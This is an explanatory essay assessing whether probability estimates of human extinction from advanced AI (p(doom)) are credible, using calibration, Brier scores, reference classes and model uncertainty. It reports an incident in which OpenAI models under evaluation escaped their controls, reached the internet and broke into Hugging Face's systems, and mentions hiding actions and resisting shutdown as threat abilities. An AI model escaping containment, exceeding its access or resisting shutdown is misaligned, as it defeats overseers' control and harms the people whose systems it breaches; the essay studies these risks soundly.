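# Whether long-range predictions of human and ecological survival under advanced AI are credible

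## The outcomes predicted and what makes a prediction credible

Most long-range predictions about whether humans and the living world will survive advanced artificial intelligence concern superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some forecasters expect such a system to end human life, while others expect it to leave people unharmed, or to protect them along with the rest of nature. Forecasters often give a probability, and people in the AI industry call theirs p(doom), short for the probability of doom.

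Estimates of the probability of AI doom span almost the whole possible range. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists an estimate of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These cannot all be good estimates of the same thing, though they may be estimates of different things.

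### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly agreed. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that present models pose little risk, but that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that the figure is Hubinger's own and not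 an official Anthropic estimate.

A day later, BBC Newsnight put the claim to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), Hinton replied that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%.

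That answer is somewhat inconsistent, since it calls 1% foolish while holding that nobody can estimate the risk. A charitable reading is that humans have never made anything more intelligent than themselves, so a person who says 1% claims knowledge that nobody has. That is a fair argument against confidence, but it gives no reason to choose 10% over 5% or 40%. Hinton came closer to what the argument supports in 2025, when, Fortune reported, he told an interviewer that the chance of AI taking control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%".

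The claims changed as other people repeated them. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report of the Hinton interview, attributes the 10% to Coxon, but his posts, as quoted by TheWrap, contain no percentage. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), a sharp critique of all such figures, gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, although his ten years, counted from September 2026, end in 2036. Combining Coxon's date with Hubinger's percentage produces "a 10% chance by 2030", which neither man said.

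### Four outcomes under one word

"Doom" is used loosely. Some people mean literal extinction by it, as Scribner notes, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hinton's estimate has been reported with similar variation. In 2025, TechSpot reported that he gave a 10 to 20% chance of AI eventually taking control from humans, while Fortune reported the same range for AI "displacing and wiping out humans". In September 2026, NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* gave the range for "catastrophic harm". Some of this variation may come from journalists' paraphrase. Still, an AI that wiped out humans would have taken control first, so a takeover must be at least as likely as extinction by that route, and the two can be equally likely only if a takeover practically always ends in everyone's death.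 Hinton may believe that it does, but we can't tell from the range alone.

Four outcomes need separate names. Extinction is the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot recover. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told CNN that he means it literally, as "the last human drawing the last breath". Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. In forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of living people within five years, which today would be about 830 million. Ecological collapse is the loss of a biosphere able to support complex life. Its opposite, ecological survival, is distinct from the survival of humans or of any particular species.

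Any of the four can happen without at least one of the others, as a few imagined cases show:

| Imagined case | Extinction | Disempowerment | Global catastrophe | Ecological collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills every human and spares other species | yes | no | yes | no |
| A virus kills a billion people; the rest recover and stay in charge | no | no | yes | no |
| AI systems take over governments, industry and armies for good, and nobody dies | no | yes | no | no |
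| AI systems turn the planet's surface over to computers and power plants | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The biosphere fails; a self-governing remnant lives on in sealed habitats | no | no | yes | yes |

The fourth case is close to what Soares describes as the default, in which machines have a goal that more computers would help them achieve and no reason to keep the world habitable for people. The first is closer to Hinton's "very nasty viruses". A forecaster could assign both scenarios the same probability of human extinction and still expect very different outcomes for forests and whales. The September statements give numbers only for humans.

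A probability of "doom" in the broad sense is only an upper bound on the probability of extinction. Someone who puts doom at 20%, counting disempowerment, may think extinction accounts for nearly all of that or for just one percentage point. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes Hinton's 10%, the 10 to 25% that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gives for a civilisational catastrophe, and the near-certainty of MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky as different numbers on the same claim, but each man was answering a different question.

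### By when, and if what

The time horizon matters as much as the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is the same every year and that the total chance over ten years is 10%. The yearly chance is then 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%, which gives a total of about 4% by the end of 2030 and about 54% by the end of 2100. The same belief about the danger can therefore sound mild or alarming depending on the date attached to it.

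Later in September, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the warnings and told an interviewer that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports. He was answering Coxon's date. Hubinger's period runs six years longer, so a person could accept both Huang's zero for 2030 and Hubinger's 10% for 2036 without contradiction, though Huang plainly would not. Forecasters also revise their dates. Hinton told Newsnight that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer.

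Many forecasts also carry a condition. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone dies *if* a company builds superhuman AI with present methods. That is a conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds, and it leaves open how likely anyone is to build the thing. Hubinger's figure has no "if" in it. The two kinds connect through a standard identity. Write E for extinction within the decade and S for the arrival of superintelligence within the decade:

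P(E) = P(S) × P(E given S) + P(not S) × P(E given not S)

Hubinger thinks present models pose little risk, so the second term is presumably small and nearly all of his 10% comes from the first. But many pairs of numbers multiply to 10%. A person who is sure that superintelligence is coming and gives it a one in ten chance of killing everyone arrives at that figure. So does a person who gives superintelligence only an 11% chance of arriving this decade but shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty that it would kill everyone. These two people disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be, so they would look for different evidence and probably want different policies.

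### Risk analysis, optimism and fatalism

Predictions about survival fall into three broad kinds. A risk analysis is a reasoned account of how a harm could happen and how likely each step is, and it is open to revision as evidence changes. Optimism is the expectation that humans and the living world will come through unharmed or better off. Fatalism is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. A fatalist can expect a good outcome as well as a bad one, for example by believing that a superintelligence must turn out kind however its makers build it.

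Risk analysis, optimism and fatalism are different kinds of things, so they don't form a single scale from hope to despair. Risk analysis is a method, and it can lead to an optimistic conclusion. Optimism may or may not be based on analysis. Fatalism is a claim about whether human choices matter, so someone can think extinction is very likely without being a fatalist. Yudkowsky is close to certain of the outcome on the present path, but he campaigns for a halt to superhuman training, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told CNN that superintelligence is "going to happen" unless people take deliberate steps to stop it, and that condition means his prediction isn't fatalistic either. An example of fatalism is the thought that Coxon urged his colleagues to drop, that they may as well keep their heads down because "it's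 happening anyway".

### What a probability can rest on

A probability can rest on an observed frequency, a tested model or personal judgement. The chance of dying on a commercial flight comes from a century of flights and crashes, which anyone can recount. Tomorrow's chance of rain comes from models based on physics and past weather. Forecasters have checked these models against the actual weather day after day, which gives people reason to trust them even for weather patterns that have never occurred in quite the same form. A probability that rests on personal judgement is a subjective probability, a number expressing how strongly someone believes something, whether or not a frequency or a model supports it.

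Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with aviation and weather to dismiss it as "a hunch with a percent sign". She is right that it is a personal judgement, and Hinton agrees. He told CNN in August that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Critics argue that governments should give such numbers no weight, but a lack of data does not by itself make a judgement worthless. Only some people's hunches come true about as often as they say, and there is a way to find out whose do.

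### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration applies to a large set of forecasts, not to a single one. It is also not enough to make forecasts useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell which days were more likely to be rainy.

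A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A good one rewards both calibration and the willingness to commit. The best-known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

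Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first occurs. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and their average is about 0.047. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance averages 0.25. Someone who says 100%, 0% and 100% gets the first two exactly right but does worse overall, averaging 0.33, because the third forecast has a squared error of 1.

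Because the score squares the error, you also get your best expected score by announcing the probability you believe. If you believe an event has probability q and you announce p, your expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Raising the number to alarm people, or lowering it to calm them, worsens the score you expect to get.

If humans survive to 2036, the rule gives a 10% forecast of extinction by that year a score of 0.01 and a 0% forecast a perfect score of 0. If humans are extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Any scores people read on this question will therefore favour whoever gave the lowest number, however reckless it was. Decades of survival would be some evidence for the low forecasts, but even a 10% forecast implies a 90% chance of survival. Scores on this question can't establish the forecasters' credibility, so it has to come from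 somewhere else.

### Five tests of a credible prediction

The first requirement is a precise claim that gives an outcome, a date, any condition and a probability, so that a stranger could tell whether the outcome had happened. Hubinger's prediction that all humans will be dead within ten years is fairly precise, although its probability of ">10%" covers everything from 11% to certainty. Huang gives an exact date, but it is unclear what he means by "end of the world".

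A credible prediction also needs evidence that bears on the claim. CNN observes that when Elon Musk promises people on Mars in five to seven years, one can ask whether his company has a working vehicle or a lander. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got past their controls, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That is evidence that AI systems can escape restraints their makers thought sound, but it is hardly evidence that they could kill eight billion people. For this reason, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates. A forecaster's standing is no substitute for evidence. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (Geo News, 2026) quotes Huang as saying of Hinton's figure, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make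 it scientific." The same is true of a chief executive's estimate of zero. Motives don't settle the question either. Hinton points out that Huang wants to sell chips, and Shendruk suspects that someone profits whenever insiders warn of extinction. Both may be right, and each is a reason to check the argument more carefully.

The forecaster should also have a record on similar questions, because no one can build a record on the question itself. It is hard to judge how similar those questions need to be. A good record of forecasting elections a year ahead may be only weak evidence of skill at forecasting the next half-century of AI, but it is better evidence than a title or a prize.

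A prediction should also state its uncertainty, including model uncertainty, which is the chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong. Model uncertainty limits how extreme an estimate can be. Suppose an argument for certain extinction has a 1% chance of containing a fatal error, and humans would survive half the time if it did. The probability of survival is then 0.5%, so the forecaster can't put extinction above 99.5%. To reach Yampolskiy's 99.99% on the same assumption, the chance of a fatal error would have to be 1 in 5,000, for an argument about a kind of machine that nobody has yet seen. Huang's estimate of zero has the same problem, since it allows for no error in the reasoning behind it.

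Finally, the forecaster should be able to name observations that would change the forecast. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sets a stricter standard. She told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out every probability between 0 and 1, including rain forecasts, since no single outcome refutes a 10% chance. Naming observations that would change the forecast is a weaker requirement but still a meaningful one, because the observations have to come before the outcome if anyone is to learn from them. Scribner lists abilities that AI systems would need to get much better at before they could threaten humanity, including long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. A forecaster can say in advance how far the estimate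 would move if such an ability appeared, or if several years of hard testing failed to find it. Hubinger has partly met this requirement, since a workable plan for aligning superintelligence would presumably lower his estimate. A forecast of exactly 0% cannot meet it, because under Bayes' rule evidence changes a belief by multiplying its odds, and odds of zero would stay at zero.

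## Whether an event without precedent can be given a probability

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore every existing estimate of the chance that AI ends human life. They develop the complaint that such figures are hunches into an argument with testable premises.

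"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" argues that a probability has no authority of its own. If someone announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it before seeing the evidence. The paper also argues that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by forbidding companies to release AI models openly, owes those people a justification, which it can only get from the forecaster.

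Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI rests on neither observed frequencies nor a tested model, because the event resembles nothing in the past and no theory covers it. The estimate therefore depends on personal judgement. Forecasters with good records can ask others to trust their judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show skill at this question. They think the current estimates for AI are unjustified, though they allow that this could change and don't deny that unique events can have probabilities.

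### Choosing a reference class

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking at similar drivers. The set of past cases is the reference class, and the share of them in which the event occurred is the base rate. No class is uniquely correct even for drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that using a different one might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the problem so severe for AI extinction that no reference class helps predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

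The obvious way to test that premise is to try some classes and compare the answers.

The longest available record is our species' own survival. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which makes the chance of surviving t years e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the paper treats any higher rate as almost ruled out. A looser standard, which rules out rates that give less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long, lowers the bound to 1 in 87,000 a year. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers it further, to 1 in 870,000. These bounds are consistent with fossils, which suggest that the median human-like species lasted about 620,000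 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record.

Hubinger's figure, at about 1% a year, is roughly 150 times the most cautious of these bounds. The two don't conflict, because the bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over the whole period, which in practice means natural ones such as asteroids and eruptions. Our ancestors' 200,000 years of survival are no evidence about the risk from AI, which they never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make the same point about nuclear weapons and climate change, and they suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. They cite John F. Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. At those odds, if even one nuclear war in a thousand would end the species, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times the bound of 1 in 14,000.

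The same method works for human-made dangers, but the records are short. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which by the one-in-ten standard rules out only a yearly extinction risk above 2.8%. There is no such record for superintelligence, so the method cannot rule out any level of risk from it.

Past technologies are another natural reference class. None of them has killed everybody, so the raw base rate is zero, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of a first occurrence after n trials without one at 1/(n + 2). If we count a hundred world-changing technologies since the stone axe, the next one has just under a 1% chance of killing everybody. If we count ten thousand inventions, the chance is 0.01%, even though the history is the same. Both counts also treat AI as a typical invention, which is disputed.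 People who see it as a rival to its makers prefer other classes, such as the meeting of the Spanish with the Aztecs or the fate of species that got in the way of humans, which give much higher probabilities.

The most pessimistic reference class is other civilisations. Astronomers have found no sign of any, and one proposed explanation is a "great filter", a barrier that almost no form of life gets past. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that AI is this barrier. Garrett assumes that technical civilisations do arise in the Milky Way and that they develop AI, and then superintelligence, early in their technical lives. If superintelligence soon destroys them, each one transmits too briefly for anyone to notice. If we used this as a base rate, our own extinction would be close to certain.

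But nobody has observed a member of this class, and the silence has other explanations, one being that life may rarely begin. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) attributes the rarity of advanced life to the statistics of survival in a dangerous universe, without any special filter. Garrett's explanation also has a gap, since a machine that replaced its makers could explore space itself. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises a version of this objection, arguing that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and self-running industry wouldn't send out at least some quiet probes.

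The "doomsday argument" uses an even stranger class, all the humans who will ever live. According to the argument, if trillions of people were still to come, anyone alive today would be improbably early in the sequence, so there are probably far fewer to come. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of this reasoning and derives a risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, without considering what the cause might be.

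Put on a common scale, the classes give these answers:

| Reference class | Chance of the end it suggests | Weakness as evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* under natural dangers | below about 0.01% a decade | contains no human-made danger |
| Humans with nuclear weapons since 1945 | below about 25% a decade | short record, different danger |
| Past technologies | 0.01% to 1% for each new one | depends on how one counts |
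| All humans who will ever live | above about 2% a decade | takes no account of causes |
| Other civilisations, if AI is the filter | close to 100% after superintelligence | no member ever observed |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the choice of reference class determines the probability, and that forecasters have only their intuition to guide that choice. They don't mention, however, that the old dangers in the natural record can't account for even a 1% chance of extinction per decade, so anyone who puts the risk that high has to believe that the danger comes from something new.

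### What survivors can infer from their own survival

Even the 200,000-year record might mislead, because only a species that survived can look back on one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the probability of any kind of catastrophe that could have wiped them out. In their model, a catastrophe strikes with probability P in some past period, and humans survive it with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it struck, given that humans still exist, is PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

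In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting on a planet like Earth (P = 0.5), and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption (Q = 0.1). Among a thousand such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and life would survive on 50 of those. Life would also continue on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 550 would be inhabited. Geologists would find traces of an eruption on only 50 of the 550, a rate of 9%, which is lower than the true rate of 50% by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly have killed everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

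Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bounds on the extinction rate against this bias by adding a step to their model, the arrival of people able to study their own past. If the extinction rate had been very high, a species lucky enough to reach this step would have had to reach it quickly, so its past would be short. Because our past is long, the bias can loosen the bounds by at most a factor of two if the step arrives by chance. It can weaken them seriously only if science always takes a roughly fixed 200,000 years to develop. The researchers find that implausible, partly because some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such things became widespread in Europe.

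Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the record of past catastrophes needs any correction for survivorship. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars. Both study how often a supervolcano has erupted on Earth. Jill would have been alive to observe an eruption that killed everyone on Earth, so survivorship can't distort her view, and she should take the observed frequency as a good guide to the true one. Thomas argues that Jack should draw the same conclusion because he has the same evidence, even though he couldn't easily have had different evidence.

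The calculation behind the factor of 5.5 is correct but omits that life rarely lasts on a violent planet. Suppose the record covers 22 periods and includes two eruptions, each of which life had a one in ten chance of surviving. If P, the chance of an eruption in each period, is 1/2 on a violent Earth and 1/11 on a quieter one, life is about 79,000 times as likely to survive all 22 periods on the quieter planet. Among planets where life survived, a record with exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely on the violent ones, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives odds of about 5,000 to 1 that the planet is quiet, so Jack can trust his geologists.

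Thomas's argument assumes that learning that one is Jack rather than Jill is no evidence about volcanoes, which he expects some philosophers to dispute. If he is right, long survival shows that the old dangers are small, and the failure of past prophecies of doom is fair evidence about the dangers those prophets had in mind. That evidence applies to AI only to the extent that AI resembles those dangers, so the conclusion again depends on the choice of reference class.

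### Asteroids, where a theory fills the gap

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate how likely an asteroid is to end a civilisation, even though nobody has seen one do so. Astronomers and geologists have recorded thousands of small impacts, and the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. Scientists can extend that relationship to estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. To find how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, they use data from nuclear tests and some assumptions from physics to work out how much dust would darken the sky long enough for farming to collapse. Every step concerns a physical system that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching it.

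A curve fitted to past data isn't enough without a physical reason to expect it to continue. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal gives the example of terrorism. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls clearly followed a power law, under which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as they become deadlier. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously. The recorded death tolls span three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the line would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller, and the slope itself changed considerably over the 50 years. Terrorism has nothing like the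 physics that gives a reason to expect the asteroid curve to continue.

Forecasters of AI risk have neither a long data series nor physics to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to predict when general AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but people also have to guess how much computation a brain does. These attempts predict only the arrival date, not whether people would lose control of the AI.

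Even for asteroids, titotal observes, scientists can estimate the chance that a dinosaur-killing one will head for Earth but can't reliably estimate whether humans would manage to deflect it. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay saw a further difficulty with AI. Forecasters can calculate the danger from an asteroid if nobody does anything, then ask how much a defence would help. They can't do the same for AI, because there is no danger unless people build it, and it is hard to picture companies building it with no effort at safety when they can hardly sell a product they can't control. The reader concluded that probabilities for AI are useless. That seems too strong, since a forecaster can state the condition ("if companies spend no more on safety than they do now"). But a probability given without a condition includes a guess about future safety work, and two people with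 the same view of the machines could disagree about that work.

### Whether a track record can show skill at rare events

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a months-long forecasting exercise, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly calm forecaster differed by a factor of 100 or more in their estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. It would be easier to decide whom to believe if one of the groups had demonstrated skill at such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither group can, and they use a thought experiment to show why.

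Narayanan and Kapoor consider two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and announces it. G knows them too but never announces less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster, and the question is how many answers it would take to establish this from their scores with 95% confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

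Let ε be G's floor of 0.01. G is wrong only on questions whose true probability is below ε, which make up a share ε of the total. On those questions, F's expected advantage is about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score, which is much smaller because the Brier score squares the error. Averaging over all the questions multiplies these advantages by ε, giving ε²/4 (0.000025) and ε³/3 (about 0.0000003).

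Luck affects the scores far more than that. An event with a true probability of 20% either happens or doesn't, and even a perfect forecaster scores much worse when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the resulting variance at about 0.1 per question, so the average score over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). The number of questions needed to detect F's advantage is therefore proportional to one over the square of that advantage. Leaving out the constants, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, this is 1/ε⁴ forecasts for the logarithmic score, or a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or a trillion. They conclude that consistent overestimation of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

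The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because the enormous numbers depend on the set-up. If F and G answered the *same* questions, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. About a hundred thousand questions would then be enough under either score, and only a thousand or so of those would involve rare events. G can also be tested without F. Of a thousand events to which G gave a 1% chance, about ten would happen if G were right, but only about five will. A larger exaggeration takes fewer events to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in a million, 300 of them in a row will fail to happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of such a run would have been only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

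People can check forecasts of rare events if they have a few hundred forecasts and assess those about rare events separately. But nobody has a few hundred resolved questions resembling extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Without a reference class, people can't check a forecaster's skill on such questions, even with a better scoring rule.

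They also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes forecasters upwards. The penalty is infinite for giving 0% to an event that then happens, but small for giving a number that is a little too high, so a person with only a vague range in mind will lean towards the top of it. This distorts forecasts less than it appears to. If you find 1% and one in a million equally believable, your best single number is their average, about 0.5%, even though that is 5,000 times the lower figure. Across many such questions, about 0.5% of the events would happen if your doubts were well founded.

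### What the numbers are good for anyway

An employee of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, published a defence of giving probabilities to events without precedent. One of its arguments is that people who avoid numbers have to use words, which are vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader can't tell whether negligible means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Their partial answer is that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, about a thousand times the figure they would call optimistic. Numbers evidently don't guarantee understanding either, but hers revealed a misunderstanding that nobody would have noticed if she had only said she was optimistic.

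One argument for giving an unprecedented event a probability is that doing so limits how far a person can consistently revise the estimate later. Let X be extinction by AI and E some earlier event, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day. Since X can't be less likely than X and E together, P(X) is at least P(X given E) × P(E), and so P(X given E) is at most P(X)/P(E). Suppose a sceptic puts X at one in a million and E at 1%. After the blackout, the sceptic can consistently raise the estimate of X to at most one in 10,000. A worried person who put X at 10% and E at 80% can go no higher than 12.5%. If either of them exceeds that limit after the blackout, one of their earlier numbers was wrong. This test needs no reference class and can be applied long before anyone knows whether X will happen, but it checks only whether a person's estimates are consistent,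 and consistent estimates can still be badly wrong.

Defenders also cite political forecasts. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate was 45% by 28 January and rose to 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that pooled judgement can pick up warning signs of an unusual event, but it does not answer the main objection, because wars have happened before and this question had an answer within three months.

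Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or effects on employment, because these resolve often enough for forecasters to build a record. But that record is useful only if the questions measure the right things. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined probability of 96% that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams. Still, if AI progress has surprised someone year after year, their views on where it leads should carry little weight, whether they are a sceptic or an alarmist.

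### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Model uncertainty remains even when a forecaster offers reasons and not just a number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so the probability of X is the sum over the two cases:

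P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Doing the same with the other term gives:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A report on a risk supplies only P(X|A). Readers have to add the rest themselves.

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe, X, at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and gives the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance if it is. Then P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, which is just over one in a million, or about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the second term. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk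 on the dangers of particle experiments. He may well have calculated correctly, but a figure that small adds almost nothing to the total in this formula, which depends instead on how likely he was to have made a mistake.

Suppose someone argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability of 99.9%. If you give the argument an 80% chance of being sound, and would put extinction at 10% if it were unsound, the probability of extinction is 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 82%. This raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 18%. The same calculation applies to optimistic arguments. If an argument that a superintelligence could not harm anyone has a 70% chance of being sound, and you would again put extinction at 10% otherwise, the probability of extinction is 0 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%.

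Ord and colleagues collected some indications of how often careful arguments are wrong. Journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2% of drug doses wrong, even with lives at stake. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. An argument can also fail because its underlying model or theory is wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers left a reaction involving one type of lithium out of their model of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about.

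These rates come mostly from mature fields. Arguments about superintelligence concern a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet and rest on concepts that researchers still dispute, so an error like Kelvin's is a real possibility. A 20 or 30% chance of a serious flaw seems a modest allowance, but it can change even a middling estimate considerably. With a 30% chance of a flaw, an estimate of 10% could become anything from 7% to 37%, depending on how likely one thinks the event is if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues remark that correcting for possible flaws barely matters for middling estimates, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, but that assumes the chance of a flaw is tiny.

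That last quantity, P(X|not A), is the method's weak point. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. People tend to fill the gap with a number that feels modest. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, being asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything here, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Ignorance about a subject doesn't make every event in it reasonably likely. Ord and colleagues face the same problem when they consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it. For AI, people have described mechanisms, so the estimate of P(X|not A) has to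 depend on how plausible those mechanisms are.

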